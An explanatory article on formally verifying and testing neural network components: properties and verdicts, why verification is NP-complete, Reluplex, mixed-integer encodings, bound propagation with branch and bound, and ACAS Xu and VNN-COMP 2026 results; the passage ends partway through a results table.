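# Proving or testing the safety of neural network components: complete verification and targeted failure search

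## What do verification and testing each claim about a neural network?

Verification and testing are two ways to check whether a trained neural network behaves as its designers require. Verification uses mathematical reasoning to prove that a requirement holds for every input in a specified set, which usually contains infinitely many inputs. Testing runs the network on particular inputs and examines the outputs. Both matter most when the network is a component that does one job in a larger system, such as an aircraft or an online service, and the rest of the system relies on its output.

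Engineers verified and tested ordinary software long before they did the same for neural networks. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces program proofs back to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Turing could prove this because "factorial" has a mathematical definition against which he could check the routine. People tend to train neural networks for tasks that have no such definition, which causes much of the difficulty in checking them.

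### The network as a function

Both methods treat a network as a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. The inputs may be sensor readings or pixel brightness values. The outputs may be a steering angle or a score for each possible class.

The network computes f in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by constants called weights, adds constants called biases, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function called the activation. A very common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases from examples. Albarghouthi's smallest network has one input and one ReLU, and computes f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), so f(1) = 3 and f(−2) = 0.

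A useful network contains at least hundreds of ReLUs, and each may be on or off depending on the input. So although all of this arithmetic is visible, nobody can tell how the network behaves just by reading its weights.

### Properties and verdicts

A property is one checkable requirement of the form

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

A property has a precondition P, which specifies the inputs it covers, and a postcondition Q, which the outputs for those inputs must satisfy. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the form that verifiers typically handle, with P and Q most often being linear conditions, such as an upper and a lower limit on each number. For the one-ReLU network above, a property might be that f(x) is at most 3 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. This is true because 2x + 1 cannot exceed 3 on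 that range. If the limit were 2, the property would be false, and x = 1 would be a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output breaks Q.

The most studied property is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same output class for every input within a set distance of a given input. For example, if the given input is a photograph that the network labels "dog" and pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 1, P could be "every pixel of x is within 0.1 of the same pixel in the photograph" and Q could be "the score for dog is the highest".

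A verifier takes the network, P and Q, and returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means no counterexample exists. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample. "Unknown" means the verifier could not decide, because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse. For example, a method that computes only rough limits may show that an output never exceeds 2 when its true maximum is 1. The verifier then can't prove or refute the requirement that the output stay at or below 1.

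Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but no number of runs can confirm a proof about infinitely many inputs. The rules of VNN-COMP, a yearly contest for verifiers that began in 2020, reflect this difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, they place the burden of proof on the tool that reported a violation, and they accept its verdict only if its counterexample works when they run it themselves.

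So accepting a proof requires a good deal of trust in the verifier, while accepting a counterexample requires none. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A complete verifier is a sound verifier that, given enough time, always ends with a proof or a counterexample. The time needed can grow steeply with the size of the network.

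### Two questions behind the word "complete"

Papers use "complete" in different senses. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) calls an algorithm complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls an algorithm complete if it returns "true" for every true property. By that definition, even a simple search for counterexamples is complete if it returns "true" whenever it finds none, although it is not sound. *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* (Pei, Wang and colleagues) uses the word for a tool's ability to find all the violations for a given dataset.

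All of these definitions describe an algorithm. Whether the properties cover everything that matters about a component depends on the specification, the precise statement of what the component must do and for which inputs. A verifier takes P and Q as given and cannot detect a missing requirement. A reader who hears that a component has passed a complete verifier may wrongly take "complete" to mean that the specification is complete.

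One well-known proof shows how far apart the two can lie. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a complete verifier for ReLU networks and tried it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives five numbers about an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. One of their properties requires that the network never choose "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In numbers, P demands

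- a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead,
- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly head-on,
- a speed of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft itself and at least 960 for the intruder.

Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues checked it, in just under eight hours of total computation. This settles the property for every input in P, but P is small. Another of their properties has the widest input ranges in the set: distances up to 60,760 feet, every bearing and heading, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The head-on property covers about 0.5% of those distances, 1.9% of the bearings, 0.7% of the headings and a fifth of each speed range, which is roughly one part in 40 million of that input space.

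Volume is a poor measure of a region's importance, and an error during a head-on approach at short range would be fatal. But Q is a weak requirement even there, because a network that output "strong left" for every input would satisfy this property. Some of the other properties cover far larger regions, but Reluplex ran out of time on the one that spans the full ranges.

### What a test needs

A test needs an input and an oracle, which decides whether the network's output on that input is right or wrong. Each judgement covers only that input. If someone has written a property, a tester can run the network on an x that satisfies P and use Q as the oracle for the output. A person can also serve as the oracle. Someone who sees a pedestrian in a photograph can mark the answer "no pedestrian" as wrong without being able to define pedestrians in terms of pixels. Testing is therefore possible even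 when there is no written property for a verifier to check. It also takes less computation than verification. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) notes that testing can handle state-of-the-art networks but does not give provable guarantees.

How much a set of tests can reveal depends on how the tester picks the inputs. Machine learning developers usually keep part of their labelled data out of training, then measure accuracy as the share of this held-out set that the network gets right. This estimates average performance on data like the data they collected. Pei and colleagues object that a randomly selected test set often contains few or none of the rare, awkward cases that cause accidents.

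Random sampling draws fresh inputs from a stated range or from a simulator, so it can reach situations that no one has recorded. But the results of earlier draws don't guide later ones. If a fault occupied a region as small as the P of the head-on property, uniform sampling would need about 40 million draws on average to hit it once. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues argued that this could not rule out faulty behaviour in a continuous network.

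Targeted testing, also called falsification, uses earlier runs or the network's gradients to steer the search towards inputs on which Q comes close to failing. It tends to find failures in far fewer runs than random sampling. Because the search favours such inputs, the share of tested inputs that fail does not estimate how often the component will fail in ordinary use.

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a 2017 essay by Goodfellow and Papernot, is an early statement of the contrast between testing and verification for machine learning. It focuses on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network err. A tester who finds n failures knows that there are at least n, but an engineer who must guarantee security wants to know that there are at most n, which testing cannot establish. Goodfellow and Papernot quoted the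 computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", and wrote that their own field should use verification but so far knew only how to test.

The second half of that sentence is out of date. The first network verifier that Goodfellow and Papernot described handled fewer than a dozen hidden units. By 2026, eleven teams were entering tools in VNN-COMP, though Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Another of Goodfellow and Papernot's observations has held up better. Verification first requires someone to define the set of legal inputs, those the model ought to handle correctly, and nobody can list all the natural inputs a model will meet. Researchers verified small neighbourhoods around known examples because people agree that any image so close to a picture of a dog also shows a dog. The true region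 of dog pictures is presumably larger, with an irregular shape that no one can readily specify. The upper bound from verification therefore applies only within P, where a proof shows there are no failures. It doesn't limit the number of failures outside P.

### Three components, and how much of their job can be written down

The collision-avoidance network is the easiest of the three to specify. Its five inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, and an expert can define "close" and "far away" in numbers. It can also be compared with the lookup table that engineers trained it to replace. Katz and colleagues worked on a family of 45 of these small networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes, while the table needs more than 2 gigabytes.

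Even so, the written requirements are incomplete and sometimes wrong. The table has entries only at discrete points, but the networks must also produce outputs between those points, where they can sometimes outperform the table. One property in the Reluplex study required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the fault was in the property. The networks' behaviour turned out to be acceptable because they are biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Albarghouthi says that writing such properties takes a domain expert, who may still miss some cases, and he is among those who think specification is harder than verification.

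A camera-based pedestrian detector receives a picture as a list of pixel values and reports whether, and where, it contains a pedestrian. No known formula over pixel values separates the pictures with pedestrians from those without. Albarghouthi makes the same point about recognising cats, and says people use deep learning for such tasks because they cannot capture them mathematically. Engineers can write only partial requirements, chiefly that the answer should not change when a given picture becomes slightly brighter or noisier. The inputs covered by a requirement (P) are as hard to specify as the required output (Q). The requirement should cover the pictures the camera will take in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no precise definition, so specifications approximate it by small regions around the training images.

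Robustness also differs from correctness. A detector that reported "no pedestrian" for every picture would be perfectly robust. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust at every possible input. If two pictures get different answers, one can be changed into the other in tiny steps. The answer has to switch at some step, and the classifier is not robust there. Someone must therefore choose where to require robustness, and a principled choice would need the missing definition of a pedestrian.

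The language model that handles requests takes a user's text and returns an answer, a draft or a refusal. Some requirements on the reply are exact: it must not exceed a certain length, must follow a format that the next program can read, or must never contain a particular password. These concern the surface of the reply, but an operator cares more that the model helps with legitimate requests, refuses dangerous ones and does not mislead, which depends on what the words mean in context. Partial properties are also harder to find for text than for pictures. Albarghouthi suggests that replacing words with synonyms should not change whether a network classifies a film review as positive. That works for a network with a fixed set of labels, but an open-ended reply can change in many acceptable ways.

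Pei and colleagues wrote that fully specifying what deep networks should do would amount to specifying the human brain. This is hardly an exaggeration for a component that answers requests in ordinary language. A person can still usually judge a single reply, though two people may disagree, and for much of what the component must do, that judgement is the most direct way available to tell whether its output is correct.

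## How does a complete verifier prove a property?

A complete verifier proves a property by searching for a counterexample and showing that none can exist. It therefore works with the opposite of Q. For the head-on property of the collision-avoidance networks, it looks for an encounter within the stated ranges on which the network chooses "clear of conflict". Ladner and colleagues explain that specification files in the VNN-COMP contest describe the counterexamples, so a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description. For a classifier with ten classes, the verifier checks local robustness by searching for a nearby input on which any of the nine other classes gets the top score.

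Many verifiers reduce the question to finding or bounding the minimum of one function. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats the requirement as part of the network's last layer, for example by subtracting another class's score from the correct class's score. The property holds if the minimum of the resulting output over P is above zero.

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods work. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

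- r = ReLU(x),
- s = ReLU(x − 0.5),
- y = r − s.

The output y is 0 when x is negative. It rises with x from 0 to 0.5 and then stays at 0.5, because s grows as fast as r beyond that point. The property y ≤ 0.6 is therefore true, and y ≤ 0.4 is false. Both results are easy to see on a graph here, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works on networks with thousands of inputs.

### Why the problem is hard

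Everything in a ReLU network except the ReLUs is linear. Each ReLU is also linear once its state is fixed. An active ReLU passes its input on unchanged, and an inactive one outputs zero. If the verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the problem becomes a linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities, sometimes with a linear quantity to maximise. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

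The example has two ReLUs and so four combinations of states:

| r | s | Inputs | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x from −1 to 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | x from 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| active | active | x from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | none | – |

No input belongs to the last row, because x cannot be both below 0 and above 0.5. The other rows prove that y ≤ 0.6.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. For one of the collision-avoidance networks, with 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90, far too many to check one by one. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) describes the same growth in logical terms. Apart from the ReLUs, the network is a list of linear conditions joined by "and", which is easy to handle, but each ReLU adds an "or".

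Probably no method avoids this growth for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that searching for a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if its solutions can be short and a computer can check them in polynomial time. An NP problem is NP-complete if every other NP problem can be translated into it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

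The proof translates a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. The network receives one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not" as 1 − x, and it computes "or" as

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

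which is 0 when all three inputs are 0 and 1 when at least one of them is 1. The last node adds up the results for all the clauses. The sum can equal the number of clauses only if some choice of inputs makes every clause true, so a fast verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

This works if the inputs can only be 0 or 1, but a network also accepts every value in between. Katz and colleagues added a small group of ReLUs to each input, meant to exclude those values. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that these ReLUs exclude nothing and replaced them with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

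Sälzer and Lange also closed a gap in the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but had not shown that a counterexample can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU and solve the resulting linear program, and the original claim still holds after both repairs.

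Some of their further results link the difficulty to the number of ReLUs. The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It also stays NP-hard when the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, regardless of how many inputs and linear nodes the network has.

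NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The proofs use networks that encode logic puzzles, but a trained network is often much easier to verify on a limited set of inputs. Practical verifiers try to prove or disprove the property after checking a small part of the 2^n combinations.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Katz and colleagues built the verifier Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the linear equations, but some may lie outside their allowed ranges. The algorithm picks a variable that is out of range and moves it back, changing others to keep the equations true. If a variable is out of range and none of the variables it depends on can move in a direction that would bring it back, the problem has no solution.

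Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Reluplex temporarily allows the output value to differ from the ReLU of the input value. It first brings all variables into range, then picks a ReLU whose two values do not match and corrects one of them. If the correction pushes another variable out of range, simplex repairs it. Once all variables are in range and all pairs match, the values describe a real run of the network, and Reluplex has found a counterexample. It can do this without fixing the state of any ReLU.

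When no counterexample exists, each repair may make another one necessary. To prove y ≤ 0.6 in the example, Reluplex can look for a run with y ≥ 0.6. The search might go as follows.

1. All of x, r, s and y start at 0. Since y is too low, simplex raises r to 0.6, which brings y to 0.6.
2. Now r is 0.6 but ReLU(x) is 0. Reluplex repairs the pair by raising x to 0.6.
3. This makes x − 0.5 equal to 0.1, so s has to rise from 0 to 0.1. To keep y at 0.6, r then has to rise to 0.7.
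4. The values of r and x disagree again. Reluplex moves x to 0.7, which takes s to 0.2 and r to 0.8.

Every round moves x up by 0.1 and leaves the same mismatch. To guarantee that the search ends, Reluplex counts the repairs to each pair and splits on a ReLU once its pair has been repaired five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. In this run, the fifth repair to r's pair brings x to 1, and Reluplex splits on that ReLU.

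If r is inactive, r is 0 and y cannot rise above 0, so that branch fails. If r is active, r equals x, and the remaining mismatch is between s and x − 0.5, so Reluplex soon splits on s as well. If s is inactive, x is at most 0.5, and so is y. If s is active, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. No branch reaches 0.6, which proves the property.

Splitting on every ReLU at the start would also give a correct answer, but it would bring back all 2^n combinations. Kuper and colleagues call the Reluplex approach "lazy" because it puts off each split until the repairs have failed. Two further techniques reduce the number of splits:

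- **Tighter bounds.** The linear equations often imply narrower ranges for the variables. If the range for a ReLU's input turns out to be entirely positive or entirely negative, its state is settled and it needs no split. In the tests on aircraft networks, splits on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the rest.
- **Conflict analysis.** A contradiction that appears after eight nested splits may already follow from the fifth. Reluplex can then undo splits eight, seven and six together, without exploring their alternatives.

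### Mixed-integer programming

Another approach is to write the whole question as one mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for these programs existed long before neural network verification, so the main task is to express each ReLU in a form they accept.

Take a ReLU with input z and output v, and suppose the verifier already knows that z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, introduce a variable d that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive. They then require

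- v ≥ 0,
- v ≥ z,
- v ≤ u·d,
- v ≤ z − l·(1 − d),
- d = 0 or d = 1.

If d = 1, the fourth line becomes v ≤ z. Since v ≥ z as well, v = z, and z cannot be negative because v ≥ 0. If d = 0, the third line becomes v ≤ 0, so v = 0, and z cannot be positive because v ≥ z. The fourth line then reads v ≤ z − l, which always holds because v = 0 and z is at least l. So the constraints hold exactly when v = ReLU(z).

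For r in the example, l is −1 and u is 1. For s, the input x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5. The verifier uses the solver to find the largest possible value of r − s.

The solver starts with an easier problem in which each d may take any value between 0 and 1. This is an ordinary linear program, and its maximum is 0.75, at x = 0.5, r = 0.75 and s = 0. The real network cannot produce these values, because ReLU(0.5) is 0.5. The solution sets d to 0.75 for r, but in the original problem d must be 0 or 1, so the solver considers those two cases separately. The maximum is 0 in one case and 0.5 in the other, so y cannot exceed 0.5.

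The efficiency of this method depends heavily on l and u. If we replace them with −M and M, where M is a very large number, the encoding still describes the ReLU correctly when d is 0 or 1. But the easier problem becomes almost useless. With M = 100, for example, r could be as large as 50.25 when x = 0.5. When Katz and colleagues tried the commercial solver Gurobi on two aircraft networks, using an encoding with a very large M, it ran out of time whenever it had to split cases.

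Tjeng and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into finding good bounds before the main search starts. They compute rough bounds for each ReLU with a fast method, and use slower linear programs only where the rough bounds don't determine the sign of the input. If u is at most 0 or l is at least 0, the ReLU is stable, meaning it has the same state for every input in P. A stable ReLU needs no d and adds no cases.

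They measured how much this matters on a classifier of handwritten digits, checking robustness to changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average and explored about two nodes of the search tree. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of only those near the given one, the average rose to 58 seconds and about 650 nodes, not counting the one-off time spent computing the bounds. This is also one reason verifiers do better with a small P. Within a small region most ReLUs tend to be stable, so far fewer than 2^n combinations remain.

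### Bound propagation

A solver that searches a large tree has to solve a linear program at every node. This is slow for big networks, and linear programs are hard to run in parallel on the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train networks. Bound propagation requires much less computation. It calculates limits on the network's values layer by layer, using operations similar to those for running the network.

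The simplest version uses intervals. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so r lies in [0, 1]. The input to the other ReLU lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so s lies in [0, 0.5]. The largest possible r minus the smallest possible s gives y ≤ 1 − 0 = 1.

This bound is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 0.6. The only input with r = 1 is x = 1, where s is 0.5, not 0. Interval bounds are computed separately for r and s, ignoring that both depend on the same x. In a deep network, the resulting looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

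Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared input by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the lines are

- an upper line, v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph;
- a lower line, v ≥ a·z, where a is any slope from 0 to 1.

The upper line is the limit the mixed-integer constraints give when d may take any value between 0 and 1. The lower line is valid because a·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

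CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, starts from the output and works backwards. In y = r − s, r has a plus sign, so an upper bound on y needs the upper line for r, which is (x + 1)/2. Because s has a minus sign, it needs the lower line, a(x − 0.5). Putting both in gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − a(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − a)x + 0.5 + 0.5a.

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its largest value over [−1, 1] is at one of the ends and equals |0.5 − a| + 0.5 + 0.5a. This bound is 1 − 0.5a when a is below 0.5 and 1.5a when a is above 0.5, so the best slope is a = 0.5, where the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75. With a = 0 the bound is 1, no better than the interval bound, and with a = 1 it is 1.5.

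In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution through each layer until only the network's inputs are left. It needs l and u for each unstable ReLU before it can draw that ReLU's lines. The verifier finds them by treating that neuron as the output and working backwards to the inputs.

A real network has too many slopes to set by hand. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adjusts them with gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any point without making the verifier unsound. If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program, which is why both gave 0.75. *Fast and Complete* also optimises the slopes used to compute l and u. This moves the lines closer to the ReLU, and the resulting bound can be tighter than the one from a linear program with fixed l and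 u.

However, a bound of 0.75 neither proves nor disproves y ≤ 0.6. The bound covers every real run of the network, but it also covers impossible ones, such as x = 0.5 with r = 0.75. Running the network on x = 0.5 gives y = 0.5, so that input is not a counterexample. An incomplete verifier stops here and returns "unknown", even though the property is true. More optimisation would not help, because no choice of slope gives a bound below 0.75.

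### Branch and bound

A complete verifier then splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. In the example, it can split on the sign of x, which determines the state of r.

- **x is negative.** Then r is 0. The other ReLU's input lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so s is 0 as well, and y = 0.
- **x is zero or positive.** Then r equals x exactly and needs no upper line. The other ReLU's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so s still needs its lower line. The bound becomes y ≤ x − a(x − 0.5), and with a = 1 this is 0.5 for every x.

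Both bounds are below 0.6 and every x from −1 to 1 falls into one of the cases, which proves the property. The verifier did not need to split on s, but it had to choose the slope again, because the old value of a = 0.5 would still have given a bound of 0.75 for positive x.

The same two cases do not prove y ≤ 0.4, because the bound for positive x is 0.5. The verifier can now split again or try a particular input. For x = 0.5, the network gives r = 0.5, s = 0 and y = 0.5, which is above 0.4. So x = 0.5 is a counterexample and the property is false.

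A verifier that did not try this input would still find it by splitting on s. For x between 0 and 0.5, r is active and s is inactive, so y equals x and is largest at x = 0.5. Once a case has no unstable ReLUs left, the relaxation is exact, and its maximum is an output the network actually produces. Branching restores completeness because the network has finitely many ReLUs to split on, so every case ends in a proof or a counterexample.

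A complete verifier can settle every question only if it has enough time. Tjeng and colleagues point out that with a time limit it behaves like an incomplete verifier and leaves some questions open, although a longer limit lets it answer more of them. In the example, the larger of the bounds for the remaining cases is a valid bound on y whenever the verifier stops. Wang and colleagues use their complete verifier in this way as a strong incomplete one.

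#### Cases that contain no inputs

Xu and colleagues noticed that splitting on every ReLU does not guarantee completeness if the bounding method ignores the conditions that define each case. Earlier papers had often assumed completeness. Suppose a verifier splits on both ReLUs in the example and reaches the case where r is inactive and s is active, which is impossible. Then r = 0, s = x − 0.5 and y = 0.5 − x. Plain CROWN maximizes y over all of P, where x ranges from −1 to 1, and gets 1.5. This is above 0.6 and no ReLU is left to split, so the verifier cannot close the case even though it contains no inputs.

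Xu and colleagues call a linear programming solver when they need to rule out such cases. Wang and colleagues found a way to do it within bound propagation. Any input in this case would have to satisfy −x ≥ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. Adding a positive multiple of something that is never negative cannot make an upper bound too low, so for any β₁ and β₂ of at least 0,

y ≤ 0.5 − x + β₁(−x) + β₂(x − 0.5).

With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 0, which is enough to close the case. With β₁ = 9 and β₂ = 10, it is −4.5. Larger multipliers lower this bound without limit, which is possible only if the case is empty.

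The multipliers also tighten the bounds for cases that do contain inputs. The verifier optimises the multipliers and slopes together by gradient steps. Wang and colleagues proved that combining this method with branch and bound is sound and complete for ReLU networks. Their tool, α,β-CROWN, is named after the slopes (α) and multipliers (β) it optimises.

#### Choosing what to split

The verifier can split on neurons, as above, or divide the range of an input. In the example, splitting on r is the same as dividing the range of x, because r's input is x itself. In general, though, the sign of a neuron deep in the network depends on many inputs.

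Input splits are simple and can work well when there are few inputs. Repeatedly halving the range of x proves y ≤ 0.6 even with plain interval bounds, though it takes ten pieces where linear relaxation needed two. But the splitting can go on forever when the limit is tight. The property y ≤ 0.5 is true, yet on any piece of width w that starts at or above x = 0.5, the interval bound is 0.5 + w, which stays above 0.5 however many times the range is halved. The number of pieces is also a problem for images. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving each range once would create 2^3072 pieces. Xu and colleagues therefore split on neurons.

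The order of the splits also affects the running time. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the largest estimated improvement. Filtered smart branching refines this rule by computing actual bounds for the few candidates with the highest estimates and picking the one with the best bound.

Wang and colleagues tested these choices on 100 robustness properties for each of three small image classifiers, with a one-hour limit per property. The figures below are averages for their "Base" classifier.

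| Bounding method | Splitting rule | Branches | Seconds | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | BaBSR | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% |
| Bound propagation with β | BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 | 6% |
| Bound propagation with β | Filtered smart branching | 208,018 | 118 | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, bound propagation processed about 500 times as many branches as linear programming in a tenth of the time. Part of this gain comes from hardware, because bound propagation can handle many branches at once on a GPU. The figures for linear programming also come from an earlier paper, so the comparison is not exact. But it suggests that, for these networks, a verifier gains more from many bounds that are quick to compute than from a few that are slow. The better splitting rule then cut the number of branches by more than half.

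Verifiers can now combine the three approaches. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN is still based on bound propagation with branch and bound, but it uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks, taking l and u from its own optimised bounds. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that remove impossible runs from the relaxed problem without removing any real ones.

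The guarantee of completeness depends on the activation function. If the activation is made of finitely many straight pieces, splitting can make the network exactly linear in each case, and Sälzer and Lange showed that the counterexample search stays in NP. Bound propagation still gives sound bounds for smooth activations such as the sigmoid, which many older networks use, and α,β-CROWN can tighten those bounds by splitting the activation's input range. But a smooth curve like the sigmoid is not exactly linear on any piece, however small, so the argument that guarantees an answer for ReLU networks does not carry over.

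## Which properties of which networks have been proved?

Only experiments can show how much complete verifiers can prove about trained networks. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have the longest record of such experiments, and the VNN-COMP contest has the broadest.

### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu describes an encounter with seven numbers. Each network receives five of them as inputs. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Engineers chose five values for the previous advisory and nine for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network has six hidden layers and recommends the advisory with the lowest score.

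Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, aimed at unnecessary turns, inconsistent advice and strong turns given too early. Property 1 covers encounters in which

- the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres),
- the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more,
- the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less.

The score for "clear of conflict" must then be at most 1,500. Property 5 requires the network to recommend "strong right" when a close intruder approaches from the left. The intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, at a bearing of 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left, and its relative heading is within 0.005 radians of exactly opposite. The network's own aircraft flies at 100 to 400 feet per second, and the intruder flies at no more than 400.

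The table gives Reluplex's results from 2017. The hours are totals over all the networks on which it reached a verdict.

| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | proved on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same encounters: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | proved on 1, refuted on 35 | 23.0 |
| 3. Head-on intruder: never "clear of conflict" | proved on 42 | 7.8 |
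| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | proved on 42 | 3.5 |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | proved on 1 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder at least 12,000 feet away: "clear of conflict" | proved on 1 | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout on 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | refuted on 1 | 11.1 |
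| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | proved on 1 | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder at least 36,000 feet away: "clear of conflict" | proved on 1 | 5.5 |

Reluplex reached a total of 166 verdicts in about ten days of computation. Some of the proofs are more informative about the networks than the head-on property is. For example, properties 5 and 6 apply to the same network and require different advisories, so a network that always gave the same advisory could not satisfy both.

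Reluplex refuted property 8 by finding an encounter in which the network's output wrongly differed from that of the original lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it.

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning each concerns a single run of the network. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that an aircraft following the advisories would avoid a collision.

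The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP used the same properties but checked the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 cases. Ladner and colleagues report a time limit of 116 seconds per case. Three tools settled all 186 within that limit, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. These include property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out, and property 1 on the four networks where Reluplex could not settle it. Where Reluplex did prove property 1, it took an average of 2.7 hours per network. In 2026, a tool called PyRAT proved each of the first 45 cases in the list of results in less than three seconds.

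Faster hardware explains only part of this. The tool nnenum ran on a machine without a graphics processor and proved all 139 true cases, although it also gave one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. Splitting a problem into cases also matters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that propagates bounds but never splits, proved only 54.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP calls each combination of a network, a property and a time limit an instance, and groups related instances into benchmarks. Anyone may propose a benchmark. The time limits of its instances should total at most six hours, though two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Tools earn no extra points for finishing before the time limit. On each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100, so a benchmark with 12 instances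 counts as much as one with 1,080.

A benchmark needs votes from at least half of the entrants to enter the regular track. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and an extended track had another six benchmarks.

| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
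| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |

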